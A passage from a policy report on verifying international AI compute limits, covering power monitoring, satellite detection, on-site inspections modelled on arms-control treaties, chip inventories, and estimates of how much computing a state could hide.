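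If a government replaced the equipment in a smelter with AI chips, the utility's records might hardly change, so the site could pass the electricity test. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit all aluminum smelters to rule this out. Satellite images might also reveal a conversion, since the chips would need cooling equipment that a smelter doesn't have.

Researchers roughly agree on the smallest site that power monitoring could find. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification at sites of 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, but give it no rating at sites of 1,000 or fewer. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider that too little to reveal a site. These judgments don't come from a trial search of utility records.

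The limit, measured in computing power, also rises as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which performance per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold about 26,000 H100-equivalents after two years, up from 10,000. Chips made in China may improve more slowly.

### Recognizing training in the power signal

A data center's electricity use can look steady from hour to hour but vary a great deal within a second. When many chips train one model together, they all calculate, then all exchange results. Power drops by about 30 percent during each exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter on a whole data center could detect this cycle.

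They simulated five-minute readings from a data center whose main job used 90 percent of the computing power. The main job was training in half the cases and inference in the other half, and small training jobs always ran in the background. The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. To follow the drift, they cut each reading into overlapping 16-second pieces, measured how strong each frequency was in every piece, and searched for the strongest frequency that shifted only gradually from one piece to the next. Their method detected at least 96 percent of the main training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the readings in which the main job was inference.

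The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32 percent. Utilities typically record a customer's use every 15 minutes or every hour, so their existing data would not show the rhythm. A verifier would need to install its own meter at the site, with the host's consent.

The result also depends on the accuracy of the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues took their training model from published measurements, but built the inference model themselves and did not check it against real readings. Facility measurements are usually proprietary, and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) likewise describes the available data on AI power use as limited. Even with good data, the method detects a rhythm without identifying its cause, so other programs with a regular cycle could trigger it, as could inference that processes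 large batches. It also can't show whether a training run is small enough to be legal.

Measurements closer to the chip are more detailed. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity, including an idle chip. A program trained on recordings of some of the models could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy when tested on the rest. Training was recognizable mainly because of the step in which the chip updates the model. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and a verifier would need physical access to use the method.

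These methods address what a known data center is doing, not how to find one. They also don't measure how much computing takes place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that power measurements alone give only a loose estimate of how much computing could be taking place, because the energy needed for one operation varies widely.

Sensors elsewhere on the grid would have trouble identifying a single data center. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-center load in Northern Virginia disconnected almost at once after a transmission line fault, according to *LLM-PowerTrace*. A sudden loss of that size slightly raises the frequency throughout the connected grid, and a distant sensor could record the change. But the change would be much smaller if a 150 MW site disconnected, and one sensor couldn't show where the load had been.

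### Power lines and substations from above

Outsiders without access to records or meters can look for the equipment that delivers the power. Scher and colleagues note that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city and needs large transmission lines. Even public satellite images show the lines that serve smelters and desalination plants of similar size. Analysts could follow lines from known power stations and substations and try to identify what each large branch supplies, which would leave far fewer places to check than searching every roof.

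A government could bury the last stretch of power line to a data center to hide it. Scher and colleagues argue that the work would take a long time and that the digging would show up in satellite images. They doubt that any large data center already gets its power this way. Someone would need to have taken images during construction, though, because grass or a road may cover the trench afterwards.

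The method probably stops working at sizes well above the smallest that matters. A 6 MW cluster needs about as much power as 5,500 homes. A supply that size doesn't need its own transmission line, so the cluster could connect to the local network like a factory or a housing estate. A violator could also use a data center or industrial building that already has a suitable connection. In either case there might be no new line to find.

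Like cooling equipment, power lines and substations give only an upper limit on the computers' power. The substation at Horinger could supply 304 MW, but Epoch AI estimated the power of the computers there at 170 MW.

### When a site makes its own power

A data center that generates all of its electricity has no utility account to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any size. They add that policies encouraging data centers to generate their own power may make doing so look normal.

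Rystad Energy reports that data center operators in China still rely mainly on the grid because it is dependable. But new data centers in the eight national hubs must get at least 80 percent of their power from renewable sources. Many operators meet such targets by buying certificates, which leave the physical supply unchanged, while others connect directly to wind or solar farms. Zhongjin's computing base in Ulanqab has 200 MW of wind power, 100 MW of solar and a battery that can deliver 45 MW for four hours. China Mobile's site in Qaidam has 122 MW of rooftop solar panels and a battery that can deliver 75 MW for four hours.

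Partial generation of this kind changes what the utility records:

*load at the meter = power used − power generated + battery charging − battery discharging*

Suppose a data center uses a constant 50 MW and its solar panels produce 40 MW at noon. The meter would show 50 MW at night and 10 MW at noon, so a search for steady loads would miss it. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a battery between the chips and the meter could also hide the rhythm of training by releasing power during each burst of calculation and recharging during each pause. An operator might install such a battery just to protect the grid from these swings in demand, so finding one would not prove an intention to cheat.

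On-site power generation is usually more visible from above. At Colossus, photographs showed more gas turbines than xAI had permits for. Turbines also need a pipeline or regular fuel deliveries, and a coal plant needs a stack and a fuel yard. Solar power takes the most space. If panels are rated at 200 watts per square meter and average a sixth of their rated output, a 10 MW data center would need about 300,000 square meters of them, 150 times the area of its building, and enough batteries to last the night.

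A nuclear reactor would be much more compact. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They conclude that a state could covertly supply hundreds of megawatts to hidden data centers, though not easily. Such a reactor would not need a transmission line or regular fuel deliveries. But a steam-driven plant typically gives off about two units of waste heat for every unit of electricity, and the chips turn that electricity into heat too. A hidden 100 MW data center with its own reactor would therefore have to get rid of about 300 MW of heat, three times as much as if it used grid power.

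## On-site inspection in arms control and in proposals for data centers

Observers cannot tell from cooling and power equipment which chips a data center holds or how many of its racks are empty. Inspectors could find out by going inside, if the host country let them. Governments have accepted inspectors at missile factories, nuclear plants and chemical plants, but each of these differs from a data center in important ways.

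### Inside a declared data center

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that inspectors start visiting data centers before any chips arrive. This would copy the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants under construction and compare them with the plans to rule out hidden rooms and piping. Data center inspectors would look for spaces that could hold undeclared servers. A power cable or coolant pipe that isn't in the plans would be a good clue, because thousands of chips can't run without electricity and cooling.

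Once the chips are in place, inspectors would take an inventory. Wasil and colleagues propose that they compare each chip's identifier with the declared list, confirm that every chip is an approved model, add up the site's computing power and look for signs of tampering. Inspectors would also read the records of large training runs and any activity logs the chips keep. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they also check the cabling between machines, which determines how many chips can work on one model.

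Inspectors can count servers much faster than they can identify every chip. The roughly 113,000 chips at Huawei's Horinger campus would fill about 14,000 servers. If ten inspectors each counted one server a minute, they would finish in three working days. If they opened every server and spent ten minutes on each chip, they would need nearly a year.

The world has millions of AI chips, and Harack and colleagues consider frequent full inspections of them infeasible. Inspectors would therefore identify every chip once, if at all, and check random samples afterwards:

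*chance of noticing a gap = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number of chips checked)*

If 1 percent of Horinger's chips had gone elsewhere, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. To detect just 100 missing chips, inspectors would have to check about 3,300. Sampling declared chips can't reveal chips in an undeclared rack, so inspectors would also have to walk through every room and count every rack.

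Seals and sensors would do some of the monitoring between visits. The IAEA puts numbered seals on nuclear material, and its inspectors later check whether anyone has broken them. Harack and colleagues mention an even simpler way to identify a piece of hardware, by coating part of it with glitter glue and photographing the pattern. They also suggest video and infrared cameras, microphones, radar and accelerometers, which could show that someone had opened a server but not what it was computing.

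Inspectors would come back on three kinds of occasion: when the operator wanted to replace or rearrange equipment, when the other side had a specific suspicion, and at random. How often they need to come depends on what arms controllers call breakout time, the time a party needs to commit a serious violation once it decides to. For a data center, that is the time its chips need to exceed the limit. At the training speed assumed in the commentary to MIRI's draft treaty, the times are:

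| Chips used for the violation (H100-equivalents) | To reach 10^24 FLOP | To reach 10^25 FLOP | To reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 4 months |

A visit every three months would be frequent enough to verify the loosest limit at all but the largest sites. Under the strictest limit, a medium-sized site could finish a forbidden run in about two days, so the parties would need inspectors who live on site or instruments that report continuously.

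Another way to slow a violator is to limit the cabling between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips exchange far more data. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cabling but would not need to see any code.

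Inspectors could also interview staff. A large AI project involves many people who might accidentally reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They like that interviews need no new technology, but consider it unclear how reliable interviews would be. A government could confine a violation to a small, loyal team, and that team could shrink as AI systems take over engineering work.

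### Demanding entry to an undeclared site

The closest model for a challenge inspection is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Under Article IX, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

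The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It can negotiate over the site's boundary and what the inspectors may see, but it must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. In the meantime, they can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave, but not people or their private cars.

A satellite image or a tip would usually prompt the request to inspect a suspected data center. Inspectors would first secure the exits, then compare the building with its electricity records and floor plans. Inside, they would look for racks, count any AI chips and ask what the building was for. If it was an ordinary cloud data center or a cold-storage warehouse, the operator could show them the ordinary servers or the frozen food.

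The timetable for chemical weapons inspections could give a violator about five days to clear the building. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers. At about 130 kilograms each, these servers weigh around 160 tonnes in total, or about eight heavy truckloads. A well-organized operator could probably move them in that time, unless inspectors or satellites were watching the exits from the start. The exemption for private cars makes sense for tanks of nerve agent but not for chips, because one car could carry dozens of them.

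An operator who removed the chips before an inspection would still leave behind heavy power lines, coolant pipes and floors built for dense racks, and would have to explain why a warehouse needed them. The leftover infrastructure would be strong grounds for suspicion but not proof, because inspectors could not count chips that were no longer there.

By 2025, inspectors had made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no member had requested a challenge inspection. A state that requests one and finds nothing looks foolish and invites the accused state to demand an inspection in return. It may also have to explain why it suspected the site, and Harack and colleagues point out that intelligence agencies would often rather keep quiet about a violation than expose a source. They also warn that a state could request access for reasons unrelated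 to the agreement. The threat of an inspection may still have discouraged some violations, but there is little evidence that the right to request one works, because no member has used it.

False alarms would make the problem worse for data centers. In the hypothetical search described earlier, 50 of the 59 buildings that analysts flagged were false alarms, so about five out of six visits would embarrass the accuser. Inspection quotas would also slow the search. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues. At that rate, visiting all 59 buildings would take more than three years.

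Baker and colleagues treat inspections for hidden data centers as a supplement to their six main layers of verification. A determined state could, for example, hide a site underwater. If a visit is inconclusive, they suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating one question in depth, then demanding closer monitoring of the site, and finally asking the operator to switch it off temporarily. A mistaken suspicion could then do less political damage, because the first step would not be an accusation.

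### Missile factories and nuclear plants

Inspectors have also lived at a site for years. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, in the Ural region, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked much like a stage of the SS-20 from the outside, so American inspectors watched the factory gate around the clock from 1988 to 2001. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

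The inspectors stayed outside the production halls. They measured any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, could open as many as eight missile canisters a year, and from 1990 used a large X-ray machine to examine part of the missile inside its canister. In March 1990, during a dispute over how to operate the machine, Soviet officials sent missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The governments agreed on a procedure within weeks. Harack and colleagues note that development of the missile-checking equipment began years before the treaty was signed, and they see the case as proof that rivals can agree on detailed rules for very sensitive places.

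Gate monitoring worked because missiles are large and rare. A canister holding an SS-25 was about 20 meters long and left by rail. AI chips fit in a bag, and trucks often bring spare parts to a data center and take away broken ones. Two ordinary servers would reach the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Guards at a data center would have to search almost everything that entered or left, as airport security does, or rely on seals and counts inside. Gate monitoring also checked what a known factory produced, so its nearest equivalent would be inspectors at a chip fab.

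The IAEA's checks of plant designs are a better match for a data center under construction, and they show how much the deadline for declaring a new building matters. Under the original rule, a country could wait to declare a plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992 the agency's board asked countries to declare a plant as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted the new rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one. The agency maintained that Iran could not change the rule on its own. In 2009 Iran admitted it was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom.

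A compute agreement would need the early rule, because builders can put up a data center in a year or two. Even then, a design check would prove less than it does at a nuclear plant. An enrichment plant needs unusual piping that stays in place for decades. An AI hall may differ from an ordinary cloud hall mainly in how much power and cooling each rack gets, and operators replace servers every few years, so accurate plans could be out of date a year after the check.

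Iraq showed the limits of inspecting only what a state declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing wrong. After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs and sent inspectors with much wider powers. They uncovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter during their earlier visits to the complex. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment.

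Data center inspectors therefore need access to the whole campus, not only the declared halls. At Horinger, an inspector could open a few doors in the northern zone and see whether Epoch AI was right to leave it out.

In 1997, the IAEA's board responded to Iraq by approving the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to add to their existing agreements. It gives inspectors access to other places on 24 hours' notice and, when they are already visiting a site, to any building there on two hours' notice. Countries must also report related activities, such as making parts for centrifuges. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which can find traces of uranium years after someone has moved the equipment.

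A chip leaves no residue that reveals what it calculated, and a finished model fits on a few storage drives that the owner can copy or erase. This may be the most important difference from nuclear inspection, where an inspector who arrives late may still find evidence. An inspector who reaches a data center after a forbidden run may find only legal chips doing legal work, unless instruments recorded the earlier activity.

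Inspectors also rarely found secret programs on their own. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries can lose inspection rights when distrust grows. The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

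### What domestic chips change for inspectors

The loss of foreign sellers' records also makes it harder for inspectors to verify the chips inside a data center. Nvidia could confirm the serial number of a chip that inspectors found in a server, but only Huawei could do so for an Ascend chip.

Inspectors could still check the serial numbers in a hall against the declared list. But Huawei could give two chips the same number and put one in a declared hall and the other in a hidden one. Inspectors who visited only the declared hall would see each number once and would not detect the duplicate.

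Inspectors could get around part of this problem by attaching their own tags to chips, an idea that arms-control researchers developed for missiles in the 1980s. Once every legal chip has a tag, any untagged AI chip is evidence of a violation, whatever its serial number. Inspectors could find such a chip in a repair shop or during a challenge inspection, and they would not need to know how many chips the country had made. The tags would not help anyone find a hidden hall.

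Inspectors must also establish how fast a chip is, because a compute limit is set in operations, not chips. They can buy an Nvidia chip of the same model elsewhere and test it. But a government might not let an unfamiliar domestic chip leave the country, and the operator could set it to run slowly during a test. Harack and colleagues explain that examining the chip more closely doesn't solve this problem, because an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. They add that nobody can prove two chips are identical, so taking apart a few dozen doesn't guarantee that the rest are the same.

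Destroying a sample of chips to examine them would still be worthwhile. Inspectors would see the die size, the fineness of the circuits and the amount of memory, which together give a rough ceiling on performance. If inspectors chose the chips at random and without warning, a government could not easily ensure they got only weak ones. They would learn the general class of chip in the data center but could not rule out a hidden function.

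Reports from the chip itself deserve even less trust. Baker and colleagues describe security features that could let a chip sign a record of each job it runs, and Huawei, Nvidia and Google have all built or announced similar features. Such technology has a poor track record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they could obtain. These failures occurred even though the companies wanted their security to work, which a chipmaker under government orders might not. China would have the same reason to doubt reports from Nvidia chips in the United States.

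Replacing untrustworthy chips would be expensive. The same authors estimate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Because of this expense, verification relies more on physical counts and instruments outside the chip when a country makes its own chips. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that inspectors' physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready yet.

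Baker and colleagues propose two kinds of outside instrument. Network taps copy a random sample of the data that chips or servers send each other, so that inspectors can check whether it fits the declared job. Analog sensors record physical signs such as power use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. With either kind, inspectors would try to account for all the computing at a site:

*unexplained computing = computing the chips could have done − computing needed for the declared jobs*

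If an operator ran a secret job, the declared jobs would seem to take too long, the chips would use more power than those jobs needed, or the detailed pattern of power use would look wrong. To check that the declared jobs were real, inspectors would pick random segments of a training run and repeat them on computers they trusted. If the results roughly matched, the operator had probably done the work it claimed, though researchers are still looking for ways to detect a cleverly faked record.

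Inspectors need to know how much work a chip does per second and per watt, and for a domestic chip that information comes from the party under inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest having the operator convert its programs to run on the inspectors' own hardware, and building a model of the chip from physical measurements. Simulating the chip in software would be more exact, but one of their interviewees warned that it would take about 10,000 times as much computing.

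Even a small accounting error could hide a violation. If inspectors could account for the work of Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents to within 10 percent, the remaining 8,100 would take nearly four years to reach 10^27 FLOP but about a day and a half to reach 10^24. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme to detect violations that use thousands of chips for several months, and they accept that outside instruments would miss smaller ones.

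To keep the error small, inspectors might need one sensor for every chip, or about 113,000 at Horinger. One per rack would be much cheaper but less precise. The best network taps would be hard to install because the connections between AI chips are often proprietary or part of the same package as the chip. Engineers would have to redesign that hardware to fit a tap, and for Ascend chips Huawei's engineers would have to do it.

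The instruments can be simple. If they use chips made with older, coarser technology, both governments could examine every circuit or watch a factory make the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install some devices outside the AI chips after a few months of concentrated work, whereas new features inside the AI chips would take several years to spread. Neither they nor Baker and colleagues report a trial of a complete system in a working data center.

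### Espionage, military sites and trade secrets

Governments have good reason to fear that inspectors will spy. In March 1999, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the UN agency's knowledge. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein had obstructed those inspections partly because he thought they would reveal how his personal security worked. Given that history, Chinese officials would not want American sensors beside Huawei's servers, and American officials would feel the same about Chinese sensors.

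Harack and colleagues reply that a visitor walking through a data center learns little of its valuable secrets, because those are in the memory, while inspectors come to see the layout, the number of servers and the cabling. Escorts can accompany the visitors, and the host can cover equipment unrelated to the agreement. American and Soviet inspectors accepted such arrangements around nuclear weapons. This reply seems convincing for a short visit, but it doesn't cover instruments that stay in the data center afterward.

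Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, openly published designs for these devices. The host would scan every device and take a random sample apart before installing any. It would also keep the devices off the internet so that they could not send data out or receive a command to sabotage the site. The inspecting side would then put each device in an enclosure that would reveal any tampering.

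Even a simple power meter can expose sensitive data if it takes readings often enough. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that someone who measures a chip's power a thousand times a second can extract data from the chip, but they consider total power use over longer periods harmless. The method that Kimpson and colleagues tested for recognizing training needs only about two readings a second from the whole building. Readings at that rate might reveal the kind of job without exposing its contents, though security researchers would need to confirm this before a government relied on it.

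The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to learn a great deal about private biotechnology companies, including their commercial secrets. AI companies would object to inspections for the same reason, since a rival could use a stolen model immediately. The proposed solution is to let inspectors test a model or a training record without seeing it.

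Inspectors could check part of a training run without seeing its data or code. During training, the operator's equipment would produce a short digital fingerprint of the data and code, called a cryptographic commitment, and give it to the inspectors. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if the operator later changed them. For a check, the operator would bring the original data to a small, jointly guarded computer center. The computers there would confirm that the data match the fingerprint, repeat the calculation and report only whether it passed.

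In Baker and colleagues' version of the center, the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, and the host controls the room around them. The host could search people on the way out and line the room with metal to block radio signals, so that only the short result leaves. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data center is thought to be secure against a serious attack by a capable state, so a building that held both countries' most valuable models would be an obvious target.

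Military sites are the hardest case. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI chips on bases with other secrets, so that inspectors never need to go there. If armed forces insist on hiding some chips, they suggest sealing those chips in container-sized data centers that inspectors examine once and then monitor remotely. After the inspection, the owner could move the containers to secret locations. Engineers have not yet designed such a container in detail, and its sensors would have to report without revealing its location.

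Armed forces might also accept more openness than they first say they will. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention both let a host country restrict what inspectors see at a sensitive site, provided it makes a reasonable effort to answer their concerns in another way. But if an agreement exempted military bases altogether, a violator could avoid inspection by building its data centers on them.

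### The diplomatic position in 2026

The United States and China began more formal talks on AI risks in the autumn of 2026, but they have not agreed to inspect each other. On September 25, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

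American companies have separately promised to give outsiders access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On September 29, six American companies signed a White House accord that includes outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

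These promises could give evaluators useful practice in working around trade secrets. But the evaluators would enter at a company's invitation, which it could withdraw, while treaty inspectors would have a right of entry that a foreign government had accepted, even at sites whose owners didn't want them. Access to Anthropic or OpenAI also wouldn't let evaluators count chips in foreign data centers, such as those in Inner Mongolia.

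China has admitted inspectors to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which offers some precedent for going further, but it was never a party to the INF Treaty or New START and has not opened its nuclear arsenal to foreign inspectors. If the two governments wanted to inspect data centers, they could begin with visits and counts fairly soon. Harack and colleagues estimate that the fuller system, with instruments and jointly guarded computers, would need at least a year of serious preparation and perhaps several.

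## Models of how much computing could stay hidden

Inspectors can visit only the places that someone suspects. Three groups have tried to estimate how much computing a country could hide elsewhere. All three rely on judgment or modeling, because no state has yet had to hide AI chips to evade a treaty.

### Three published estimates

An appendix to MIRI's draft treaty sets out a timetable for finding chips. Scher and colleagues expect governments to begin monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, every cluster above 1,000 by the tenth day and every cluster above 100 by the hundredth. Clusters of 16 to 100 could take two years. Large clusters come first because they can exceed a limit soonest and are easiest to find.

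The appendix also rates how useful each method would be for one country checking another:

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful | no rating |
| Power monitoring | very useful | very useful | no rating | no rating |
| Supply-chain records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
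| Mandatory declarations | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Inspections | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | no rating | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful |

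At 1,000 H100-equivalents and below, every top-rated method depends on records, informants or entry to the building. Domestic chip production weakens several of these methods. If Huawei delivers chips to a secret government project, the sales records and declarations come from the country under suspicion, and the chips may never pass through a black market. Inspectors still need a reason to visit a particular building. Whistleblowers are the main source left, and Scher and colleagues expect some to come forward because governments would sign such a treaty only if many people feared AI. Whistleblowing seems less certain in a country that punishes leaks severely.

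Scher and colleagues also argue that monitoring the largest clusters would quickly cover most chips. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold much of the total, and fitted the curve to a public dataset. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of this kind, with more than 500 systems, and estimates that it captures only 10 to 20 percent of what exists. The dataset includes only systems that had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when they started operating. The largest systems now have more than 100,000 chips, so a new cluster of a few hundred would not qualify. Such data therefore offer little support for the curve at the small end, where hidden clusters are most likely.

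Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state conceals them, but they suggest a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. They start with the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI could not trace to a specific company. They think further research could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they take that figure as the limit.

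This bound is loose, since a cluster of a million H100-equivalents would need about 1,000 MW and be one of the largest in the world. It also assumes that outsiders know how many chips exist. If China had made 500,000 more H100-equivalents than outsiders believed, the bound would be 500,000 too low.

Researchers have only begun to study particular kinds of hidden site. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judged that undersea data centers are a comparatively unlikely way to hide computing and are easier to detect during construction and maintenance than in operation.

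The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the most reassuring estimate. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide easily, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

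The missing 1.5 percent appears to come from the group's model of a covert project. The model assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's effort and America's countermeasures are competent. It estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 98.5 percent figure is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the group's range.

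The model's median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because the scenario projects a world total of about 200 million by the start of 2029. The median doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

*Introducing Plan A* applies the percentage to China alone and concludes that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips would be in monitored sites. But the model's range is a share of the world's compute, of which China has only a small part. Today, 1.5 percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about 300,000. ChinaTalk estimates that about 1.8 million are inside China, so 300,000 could be one-sixth of China's total.

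The AI Futures Project calls its model a best guess and says it remains substantially uncertain. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and the group says further research could greatly improve the analysis. In the scenario, both governments are confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because of better technology such as reliable lie detectors. The group thinks investigators would very likely find a project of that size even without such tools, but is less sure of this.

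The group can accept some computing staying hidden because it calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. Monitored projects would meanwhile have hundreds of times as much computing. This reasoning fits Plan A, which lets legal computing keep growing. It is much less reassuring under a strict compute limit, because even a small covert project could overtake companies that had stopped to comply.

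### From hidden chips to a training run

To judge whether a hidden stock matters, one can calculate how long it would take to exceed a limit:

*training time = limit in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip × share of that speed in use)*

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but in training it spends much of its time waiting for data. If chips average 40 percent of their top speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, 10^25 in about a month and 10^27 in about eight years.

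The draft treaty's commentary assumes that the same chips train 2.5 times as fast, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed. Some training runs can't use 8-bit arithmetic throughout, so the slower rate is a more cautious estimate of what a violator could do. A verifier who wants a safety margin should plan for the faster rate.

The same formula gives the number of hidden chips that a violator would need to finish in a given time. At the slower rate, in H100-equivalents:

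| Time available | To exceed 10^24 FLOP | To exceed 10^25 FLOP | To exceed 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 100 days | 290 | 2,900 | 290,000 |
| 1 year | 80 | 800 | 80,000 |
| 3 years | 27 | 270 | 27,000 |

Suppose verifiers can find any site above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size Clymer's test of satellite images suggests. Every number in the last column is larger than that, so verifiers could detect a violator working at a single site. Every number in the 10^24 column is at most a tenth of that size. Under a limit of 10^25, only a violator trying to finish very quickly would need a site large enough to find. This method could therefore be adequate for the two loosest proposals but nearly useless for the strictest.

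A violator probably wouldn't let a run continue for many years, because algorithms improve in the meantime. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a certain date and must choose its algorithm when the run begins. A longer run provides more computing, but the algorithm is older. If the FLOP needed for a given capability fall threefold each year, the value of a run that lasts *t* years is proportional to:

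*t × 3^(−t)*

This is highest when *t* is 1 ÷ ln 3, or about 11 months. The one-year row is therefore the most realistic in the table, unless the agreement also slows research on algorithms.

The table also shows what share of a country's chips verifiers would need to locate. If China has 1.8 million H100-equivalents, verifiers would have to find 95.6 percent of them to leave fewer than 80,000, the number needed to exceed 10^27 FLOP in a year. The share rises to 99.96 percent for a limit of 10^25 FLOP and 99.996 percent for 10^24. These shares are somewhat too strict, because missing chips may be broken, idle or scattered among owners who never use them together.

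Confirming that verifiers had reached such a share would require knowing the total. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. That range is much wider than the remainder that even the loosest limit allows, and Epoch AI's range is wider still.

### Falling compute needs

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual fall in the FLOP needed for a given capability, which has a large effect over the life of a treaty. They estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the draft treaty's limit. If the trend continues, a developer could match that model by early 2027 with a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty would allow.

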